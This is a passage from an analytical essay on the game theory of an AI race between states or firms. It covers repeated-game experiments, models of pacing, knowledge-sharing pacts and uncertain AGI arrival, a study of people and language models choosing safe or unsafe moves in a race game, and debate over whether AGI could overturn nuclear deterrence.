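When the chance of another round is 1/2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in game 2 but not in game 1. Both players cooperated in almost 19% of rounds in game 2 and in less than 3% in game 1, so the theory correctly predicted which game would have more cooperation. Even so, most pairs in game 2 failed to achieve mutual cooperation, though it was possible and would have made them better off.

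Experience does not always solve this problem. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each. They tested six combinations, pairing a 1/2 or 3/4 chance of another round with one of three sizes of reward. In the one combination where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it declined to low levels as the students gained experience. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in the other five, but it did not always grow, and it reached high levels only when the reward and the chance of another round were both large enough.

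Part of the explanation is the risk of cooperating while the other player defects. The grim-trigger condition leaves out the payoff from that outcome, called the sucker's payoff, because it assumes that each player expects the other to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also calculated a stricter threshold for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect in every round.

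| Reward (temptation 50, punishment 25, sucker's payoff 12) | Threshold if the player trusts the other | Threshold if the player is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Passing the stricter threshold helped on average, but in several of those sessions cooperation still declined.

For the two states in the shared table, this kind of doubt raises the bar from 0.5 to 0.6. If the payoff for holding back alone were −5 instead of 0, the bar would rise to 0.8 for a doubtful state but stay at 0.5 for a trusting one. A government that fears a disastrous loss from holding back alone therefore needs much more confidence in its rival, or much more patience, than the usual formula implies.

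*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled the data from many such experiments and again found that people were more likely to cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium. In an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette, players who saw only a noisy signal of what had happened cooperated less as the noise increased.

Students playing for a few dollars are a weak guide to what governments would do. Governments can negotiate and inspect, which should help them, but they don't have an agreed table of payoffs. The experiments also kept the payoffs fixed from round to round, the condition Oye thought hard to meet.

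### A race with no finish line

Fudenberg and Koh drop that condition in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). Progress accumulates in their model, but no level of capability wins the race. The players are two profit-maximising companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it moves above, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

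A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always develop at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold advance together at speed g. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait. Pacing works only if it starts early enough. When the firms are too far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger, so they keep racing.

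Which pattern can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing danger. There are two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | Both are equilibria |
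| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, racing is more profitable even after accounting for the risk of disaster, and the firms are in Oye's deadlock. The upper cutoff is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is larger than this, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

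In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. For firms that start level at the safety threshold, each firm's payoff, as a multiple of the initial rate of profit, is 0.400 under permanent pacing and 0.345 under permanent racing. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. If a leader with a small head start slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would have got by racing from the start. The leader does better by slowing down if the rival stops racing once it has caught up.

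In this model, unlike Tan's, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm in the middle region can avoid the danger by slowing down if it expects the other firm to follow. Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because pacing then gives up less growth. If the hazard were constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4.

Patience matters less than in the simple repeated game. It favours pacing when the danger grows during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. If the danger stays constant, the cutoffs don't depend on patience.

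The reason is that each firm sees the other's speed at every moment and can respond at once. In the earlier formula, this is like letting k shrink to zero, so that a firm that cheats gains nothing before the punishment begins. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing.

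### Hidden progress

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals see their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model. Each firm's capability stays hidden for a period L before the firm deploys it, and only deployed systems create profits and danger.

A firm that cheats can now race for the whole period before its rival notices. This gives it a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps because both firms then race at the same speed. Grim trigger can still end the joint pacing, but it can't undo the lead.

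If the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only when the delay is no longer than some limit. With a constant hazard and the other numbers from the example, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | No limit |

A racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time. If detection takes 0.61 units of time, a firm that cheats builds a lead that raises its profits about 84% above what it would have earned by pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, that gain is just too small to make cheating worthwhile. At a hazard of 0.6, even a delay one-seventh as long would be barely short enough to deter cheating. Firms that see only moderate danger therefore need much faster detection than firms that see great danger.

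Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, follow their internal work. The equivalent between states would be giving foreign or international inspectors access to systems that a government may regard as military secrets. Even with good inspection, mutual racing remains an equilibrium for any delay above zero, so the firms would still need some reason to trust each other.

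In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop only once and for good, so a firm cannot punish its rival by starting again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will still stop in time, because each knows that if it stops, the other will follow. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster is certain.

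Faster detection has a drawback in this setting. Each firm would prefer to stop second, and it loses little by waiting for the other to go first if it can quickly detect that the other has stopped. If each firm has some doubt that its rival would ever stop, faster detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, though that equilibrium returns once detection is fast enough. If the firms have very little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

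### A pact between a leader and a laggard

The models discussed so far treat the two sides as equals or allow the trailing side to catch up. A leading state may not want to give up its lead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain that preserves it. Each state in their model can respond to what the other has done, unlike in the model of Stafford and colleagues.

Two states do research that leads to ordinary advances in AI. Each discovery has some chance of being the breakthrough to transformative AI, which permanently benefits the state that owns it and permanently harms the other. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both sides. A state that is ahead can share some of its knowledge with the other.

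Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing, or the laggard starts its own research, both return to the race permanently. The leader is guaranteed to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

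Whether the pact holds depends on the gap and on how valuable ordinary advances are. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes even without a deal. If they are worth a great deal, the states race at any gap. In between, when the stakes of the breakthrough are high, the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager work through a case of this kind:

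| Gap in units of knowledge | Leader | Laggard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 | Shares | Holds back | Pact |
| 3 or more | Stops sharing | Would hold back | Race |

A close laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a distant one poses so little threat that the leader has no reason to offer anything for its restraint. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from 4 per round to 1, the pact fails at every gap because the leader fears losing too little. Higher stakes can therefore make this bargain easier, whereas in the one-shot models a larger prize for the winner made restraint harder.

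Sharing knowledge preserves the laggard's ability to return to the race, which paying it in money does not. If the leader paid in money, the gap would grow with every discovery until the laggard was too far behind to pose a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it is too late. The leader will expect that and stop paying sooner, and in some cases the deal collapses before it begins.

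Restraint can hold without perfect inspection. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. For some payoffs it still prefers not to, because research is expensive, an accident would expose the secret work, and the leader shares its older discoveries anyway. In another extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. This also works in some cases, but the agreement can break down if the leader happens to have nothing new to share when a transfer is due.

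Stafford and Trager take their title from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. A similar bargain for AI would reverse current American policy, which tries to keep advanced chips and model outputs away from Chinese developers. Trump's argument that a country in the lead should not share matches the model's prediction for a leading country that thinks its rival is too far behind to catch up. A government that took China's chances more seriously would have more reason to consider a deal. The model can't be used to judge whether a lead of about seven months is small, large or in between, because its units of knowledge can't be converted into months.

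The pact also lasts only until the breakthrough, when the leader keeps its final discovery and, in the model, neither state can do anything more. A laggard that joins therefore accepts that it will lose the race, in exchange for shared technology and fewer accidents before then.

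## When any round may be the last

The pact between a leader and a laggard ends at the breakthrough. If AGI settles the rivalry, any other arrangement between rivals will end there too, because a state has no reason to fear punishment that would come afterward. How much this weakens restraint in the years before depends on when governments expect the breakthrough and how much they value reaching it first.

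### A known last round

Suppose two governments both know that AGI will arrive at the end of the tenth round, and that nothing they do to each other afterwards will matter. Their situation resembles the fixed-length games that Dal Bó ran. Each has nothing to lose by racing in round ten, so neither can gain anything by holding back in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. When the last round is known, the reasoning holds even if the governments are patient and would gain a great deal from mutual restraint, and it holds for a hundred rounds as well as for ten.

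The argument also undermines threats that depend on reputation. A textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games*, gives the example of a chain store that faces a newcomer in one market after another. The store could fight the first few at a loss to deter the rest. But everyone knows that it will share the last market peacefully, because it has nobody left to deter. Fighting in the second-to-last market therefore deters nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first. Economists call this the chainstore paradox.

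People do not use backward induction at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" players behaved as backward induction predicts. In Dal Bó's games of known length, students initially cooperated more than 20% of the time, then learned to defect with experience. Governments will not get to practise on a series of AI races, so a known final round might weaken restraint less than the theory implies. But their advisers can work through the argument for them.

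### An unknown last round

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, so that 1 − p is the arrival chance. A payoff in the next round now has value only if there is a next round, which makes it worth δp today instead of δ. The grim-trigger condition becomes

δp ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the shared table, the right-hand side is still 0.5, so a government with a discount factor of 0.9 needs p to be at least 0.56. The threat of a permanent race therefore deters it as long as the arrival chance is at most 44% a round.

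Slow detection lowers this limit sharply, because AGI may arrive before the rival notices cheating. If the rival needs k rounds to respond, (δp)^k must be at least 0.5.

| Rounds before the rival responds | Highest arrival chance per round that sustains restraint (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 12 | None |

Impatience and an uncertain ending enter the formula in the same way, but they are different. Frechette and Yuksel (2016), who compared several ways of creating repeated games in the laboratory, point out that some real situations are closer to one than to the other. In a market that firms often leave, a relationship may end at any time. A political party usually survives, so it is more natural to think of it as caring less about later payoffs. Great powers are long-lived too, but the prospect of AGI would add a risk that their relationship ends, a risk that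 had mostly been absent apart from nuclear war.

Backward induction can undo restraint even when neither government knows which round will be the last. Suppose both expect the chance of a final breakthrough to rise as the technology improves, and both know the year from which it will be too high for any threat to deter cheating. They will then race from that year on, whatever happens earlier. Because neither can be punished later for cheating in the year before, both will race then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present. Restraint therefore requires both sides to expect, at every point, enough future dealings for threats to deter cheating.

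Tan describes a related problem in a model where inspection slows the race during development but adds instability in the final "breakout" stage. Inspection reduces k in the formula, but quick detection helps little when too few rounds remain for any punishment, which may be one reason for the instability.

### RAND's many-round race

So far the last round has carried no special prize, but the arrival of AGI would give one state a large one. Each state's chance of winning it depends on which states are racing when AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues model this by placing their one-shot game inside a repeated one.

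In each round, each country chooses to restrain itself or race. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the game ends with the one-shot payoffs. The country that comes first gets A and the other gets B, and both lose c if either raced. A country that restrains itself while the other races comes first with probability x. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, and each country collects an interim return from ordinary progress in AI and plays another round. The interim return is C for each if both restrain themselves and D for each if both race. If only one races, it gets F and the other gets E.

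Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Let u be its expected payoff when AGI comes and v its interim return. Its total is

u + [p/(1 − p)]v.

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the expected number of rounds that pass without AGI. It is nine when the arrival chance is 10% and one when the arrival chance is 50%. Against a rival that always restrains itself, restraint is then better if

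[p/(1 − p)](C − F) > (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

When the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, the right-hand side is positive. If racing alone also brings a higher interim return than mutual restraint (F > C), the left-hand side is negative, so restraint fails whatever the arrival chance. Repeating the game does not sustain restraint if neither country reacts to the other.

Now suppose both countries follow grim trigger. A country that always restrains itself expects

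0.5A + 0.5B + [p/(1 − p)]C.

If it cheats in this round, one of two things happens:

- With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives at once, and the cheat gets (1 − x)A + xB − c.
- With probability p, AGI does not arrive. The cheat gets F now, and both countries then race until AGI comes, which is worth 0.5A + 0.5B − c + [p/(1 − p)]D.

Comparing the two totals, restraint is better when

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

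Cheating costs a country the amount on the left of this inequality. The harm c counts in full because, after a breach, at least one country will be racing when AGI arrives, whichever round that is. The other term is the interim return the country loses when a permanent race replaces mutual restraint. The right-hand side is what the country gains by racing alone for one round. It has a better chance of coming first if AGI arrives in that round, and it collects a higher interim return if AGI does not.

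If AGI is certain to arrive in this round, p is 0 and the condition reduces to the one-shot game's test, c > (0.5 − x)(A − B). When AGI is very unlikely in any given round, the expected number of rounds is so large that restraint holds whenever C is greater than D.

### A worked example

In this example, the interim returns are the payoffs from the shared table, so C = 3, D = 1 and F = 5. As in the earlier one-shot example, x = 0.3 and c = 10. The table below compares the two sides of the condition for two sizes of first-mover advantage.

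| Arrival chance per round | Cost of cheating | Gain from cheating if A − B = 100 | Gain from cheating if A − B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| 10% | 28 | 5.6 | 23.6 |
| 20% | 18 | 7.2 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 102 |
| 70% | 10.9 | 15.2 | 141.2 |

With an advantage of 100, grim trigger can sustain restraint as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is no more than 50%. That limit falls to about 11% when the advantage is 1,000. If a round lasts a year, an 11% chance per round means even odds of AGI within about six years. Two governments that both expected AGI sooner could not rely on grim trigger if the advantage were that large.

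A higher chance that AGI arrives in any given round weakens restraint in two ways. First, it leaves fewer rounds in which to punish cheating. When the chance rises from 10% to 50%, the expected number of rounds before AGI falls from nine to one, and the loss from cheating falls by 16, whatever the size of the advantage. Second, it makes the round in which a state cheats more likely to decide the race. The same rise adds 6.4 to the gain from cheating when the advantage is 100, and 78.4 when it is 1,000.

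A larger first-mover advantage works only through the second effect, because it makes one round of cheating more tempting but does not weaken the punishment. This is why an early finish and a decisive one are separate worries. In the example, if the advantage is below 50, restraint holds however soon AGI is due. If it is 10,000, restraint holds only when the chance of AGI arriving is below about 3% a year. At that threshold, AGI has even odds of arriving within about 21 years.

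These limits depend on several simplifications. First, Abraham and colleagues do not discount payoffs between rounds. They treat A and B as present values, and an interim return counts the same in round twenty as in round one. Adding a discount factor of 0.9 to the example lowers the highest tolerable arrival chance from 50% to 44% for the smaller prize, and from 11% to 6% for the larger. Discounting therefore reduces the limit by a greater proportion when the prize is larger.

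A more questionable assumption is that the arrival chance is the same whatever the countries do, so racing affects who is likely to get AGI first but not how soon it arrives. Yet a slowdown is largely meant to delay AGI. Suppose instead that the arrival chance is 50% if anyone races and 25% if both countries restrain themselves. With an advantage of 100, restraint then beats cheating by 6, whereas before the two were equal. With an advantage of 1,000, however, mutual restraint would have to cut the arrival chance from 50% to about 3% to remove the temptation to cheat.

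In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint postpones the end of the game, because only a disaster ends it and firms that keep pace with safety run no risk of one. Restraint gives these firms a long future, so they have more to lose by cheating. A government therefore has an additional reason to hold back if it expects the contest to end in an accident rather than with a winner.

Abraham and colleagues note that the chance of AGI arriving may rise as knowledge accumulates, which would bring back the problem of a foreseeable last round of restraint. They also note that AGI may never arrive. Two further assumptions favour restraint, namely that each country sees a breach after one round and that mutual restraint has a higher payoff than mutual racing before AGI arrives. If racing together brought better products and more revenue, D would be larger than C, and every extra round before AGI would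 be a reason to race. The assumption that the game ends when AGI arrives, even if A is barely larger than B, works against restraint, since a loser only slightly behind could presumably still retaliate.

### A race with a set number of steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) varies the distance to the finish directly. In its model, two developers must each complete a set number of steps to reach "AI supremacy". In each round, a safe developer completes one step at a cost of 1, while an unsafe developer completes 1.5 steps at no cost. The two share a benefit of 4 each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins 10,000. A developer that is always unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe developer, which then loses that round's benefit.

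Han and colleagues do not ask what a perfectly rational developer would do. They simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. The players can be always safe, always unsafe, or follow tit-for-tat. With a 60% chance of a setback and no inspection, the paper's formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| Pairing | Finish after 100 steps | Finish after 1,000,000 steps |
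|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat | 51 | 1.0 |
| Always unsafe against tit-for-tat | 61 | 0.8 |
| Tit-for-tat against always unsafe | 2 | 2.0 |
| Always unsafe against always unsafe | 31 | 0.8 |

In the short race, cheating a retaliator yields 61, more than the 51 that two retaliators earn together. The retaliator starts safe and falls half a step behind in the first round. From then on it matches its rival's speed, which keeps the gap from growing but never closes it, so the retaliator loses the whole prize.

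In the long race, the prize comes to only 0.01 per step, and the benefits earned along the way matter far more. A developer that provokes retaliation gains half a step at the start, which is worth almost nothing, and then loses its speed advantage in every later round.

In Han and colleagues' model, reciprocity helps safe behaviour spread when the finish is far off, but not when it is near. The test is whether a strategy earns more than its competitor, on average, against an opponent that is equally likely to be of either kind. Near the finish, always-safe and tit-for-tat both pass only if the chance that unsafe development causes a setback is above 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of an unsafe developer. With s = 1.5, this threshold is 78%. Far from the finish, and without inspection, it is 64% for always-safe but only 25% for tit-for-tat.

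The 25% figure is probably too favourable. A retaliator facing an unsafe rival cuts corners in nearly every round, but the formulas assign it no risk of a setback. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 50%. That is still below the 64% threshold for unconditional safety, so reciprocity helps in a long race, though by less than the paper implies.

Whether the finish counts as far off depends on the size of the prize as well as the number of steps. With a prize of 10,000 and a benefit of 4 a round, the prize and the benefit have equal weight at 2,500 steps. A prize ten times as large would move that point to 25,000. As in RAND's model, a more valuable finish has much the same effect as a nearer one. Adding developers also makes safety harder to sustain near the finish, because it becomes more likely that one of them will cut corners and win.

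None of the three strategies depends on how close the race is to its end. Two retaliators share the prize however long the race lasts, but a developer that stayed safe until the last step and then took one shortcut would win all 10,000 with almost no risk of a setback. The model therefore leaves out the last-round temptation with which backward induction begins. It shows that reciprocity can survive against players who are always unsafe, but it does not show whether reciprocity can survive against players who wait for the right moment to take a shortcut.

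### The race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a short version of this race online for money. Two players took the roles of companies and chose Safe or Unsafe in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

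Only the winner faced the danger, or both players if they tied. A player who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group. A player who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. Of the 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In a single round of this game, two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones, which makes the round what Oye calls deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is worthwhile only because of the setback at the end. The table shows what a player could expect from a whole race by sticking to one choice, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

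| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56.4% |

When the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, two players who always chose Safe would have earned at least twice as much as two who always chose Unsafe. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference. This was the main comparison the researchers had planned in advance. They added a group with a 10% maximum risk later, and it was somewhat more reckless than the other two.

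The rules partly explain this. If both players otherwise choose Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that choice doubles the prize from 50 to 100 and carries a setback risk of only about 7%. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can also use strategies that respond to the rival. At 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they compare is tit-for-tat starting with Safe. A tit-for-tat player who meets an Unsafe rival finishes half a step behind, and so keeps its round earnings without facing the setback.

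In the main analysis, the rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice. In one version, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. This looks like the reciprocity that restraint in repeated games depends on, although here it mostly spread unsafe behaviour. The evidence is exploratory, because the researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had found nothing. Another analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a smaller effect that narrowly misses statistical significance. Willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict players' behaviour in the race.

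The effect named in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the size and even the direction of the estimate depend on how the researchers set up the analysis.

### The race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same two-player race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 56% for people. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

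The models also differed in how their choices changed with risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe 100% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 72% when it was 60%, and 54% when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% throughout. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Choices varied far more from person to person than between copies of any one model.

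These figures are weak evidence of strategic reasoning. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven compared, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Wording also affected the models' choices. When the researchers described a company's executive as extremely willing to take risks instead of extremely cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

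Neither experiment tests the claim that reciprocity fails when the finish is near. Every race had the same stopping rule and the same prize, so the results can't show whether these people or models would have been more careful with the finish further away. A direct test would keep the payoffs fixed and vary only the chance of another round, as Dal Bó did with the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The setback in these races harmed only the player who had cut corners, whereas the accidents that worry governments would also harm their rivals and everyone else.

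### Beliefs about the finish

The researchers told players in these experiments the chance of another round, but governments have to form their own view of when AGI will arrive. Dal Bó observes that the discount factor in a repeated game includes the players' beliefs about whether they will meet again. A mistaken belief that AGI is near can therefore end restraint, and one that it is decades away may preserve restraint until AGI arrives.

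In *The Shadow of the Past*, Leopold-Wildburger studied teams playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing its length or the chance of another round. The teams met a new opponent twice. They apparently used the length of earlier games to guess when the current one would end, and then behaved as if it had a fixed end. Governments have no earlier AGI races to learn from, but they might treat a well-known forecast in the same way. A date that both sides took seriously could then set off the unravelling that an uncertain date prevents.

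Restraint also requires both governments to expect enough future rounds. In the example with an advantage of 1,000, suppose State A puts the arrival chance at 5% a round and State B puts it at 20%. By cheating, A would lose 48 and gain 13.8, so it prefers to keep the agreement. B would lose 18 and gain 43.2, so it prefers to cheat. If A knows what B believes, it expects B to race and does best by racing too, so the agreement fails even if A's estimate is correct.

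Expectations about the size of the prize matter in the same way. If A expects the winner's advantage to be 100 and B expects it to be 1,000, an arrival chance of 20% is low enough to sustain restraint by A but too high to sustain it by B. Such disagreements can't arise in RAND's model, which assumes that both countries have the same information and view of the risks.

Han and colleagues suggest that talk about how close AGI is could influence the race. An official who announces that AGI is only a year or two away, perhaps to win a larger budget, also tells the rival government that little time remains for punishment. Saying that AGI is far off may not undo the damage. A state secretly close to AGI would want its rival to believe the same thing, so the rival has reason to discount such reassurance unless it can check the evidence itself.

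## Would AI end the rivalry?

In RAND's model of a many-round race, the game ends by rule when AGI arrives. In reality, AGI would end the rivalry only if the winner got so far ahead that the loser could never again do it serious harm. A state that came first without such a lead would still have to deal with its rival.

### From a short lead to permanent dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the original argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". Bostrom compared the leading project's head start over the next with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes weeks and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else starts and can then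 stop the others from catching up. If it takes decades, several projects will be going through it at the same time, and none is likely to get too far ahead for the others to catch up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that if AI improves very quickly, a lead of a few months could be decisive, because the leading country might have vastly superhuman systems while its rival has roughly human-level ones.

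AI could improve very quickly if it took over AI research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a small lead could then grow. Better AI would do better research, which would produce better AI, so the first group to automate its research would pull away from the rest.

Suppose a follower is seven months behind and automated research makes progress ten times as fast. (Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse as expecting the same speedup, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.) In the seven months before the follower automates its own research, the leader makes as much progress as would previously have taken nearly six years. The follower then speeds up too. The gap in capability is now much wider, but the follower still reaches each level seven months after the leader. To make its lead permanent,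 the leader has to use those months. IAPS suggests it could interfere with its rivals' AI development while building up an economic, industrial and finally military advantage.

Faster growth would help with this. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years. Rendall and colleagues add that economic growth could accelerate on a similar scale if physical resources did not limit it.

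But a much richer state still has to fear a rival with nuclear weapons, so the argument holds only if AI also undoes nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on a second strike, which is a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, described three ways to remove that ability. A state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could make the splendid first strike practical.

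If all these steps hold, the loser cannot respond. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the winner's monopoly as "near infinite" and concludes that mutual assured destruction would no longer deter anyone. Tan's model rests on the same assumption.

### Why the loser might stay dangerous

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon disputes the nuclear step. His main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half the population of South Korea, 7% that of the United States and 2% that of China. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States' far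 larger arsenal and economy have not given it any noticeable power to stop the North Korean weapons programme.

Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about what is at stake. So even enormous growth from AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear rival, or coerce it over its vital interests.

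The North Korean example shows that wealth and conventional forces do not offset nuclear weapons. It does not rule out AI finding and destroying those weapons, so Fearon examines each method separately.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real target. If a plan has 1,000 essential steps and each works 99.9% of the time, they all work only 37% of the time. AI could improve those odds, but Fearon doubts AI could reliably estimate them for an event that has never happened.

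Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which concludes that AI could not make a splendid first strike possible. The attacker would have to combine readings from huge numbers of sensors into one accurate picture (sensor fusion). Geist argues that even a quantum computer may be unable to solve this problem for a whole arsenal, and that the defender can make it harder by adding decoys. This is the most ambitious and least certain part of the case, because a problem that is unsolvable in general can still have good approximate solutions in particular cases. However, an attacker would need an approximation with almost no errors, since a single missed submarine could be disastrous.

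Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that submarines are hard to find because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of a rival's ten submarines at sea, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one survived.

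A worried state could also put its weapons in new places. Fearon mentions the seabed, distant orbits and hiding places inside the rival's territory. He also passes on a suggestion that, if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

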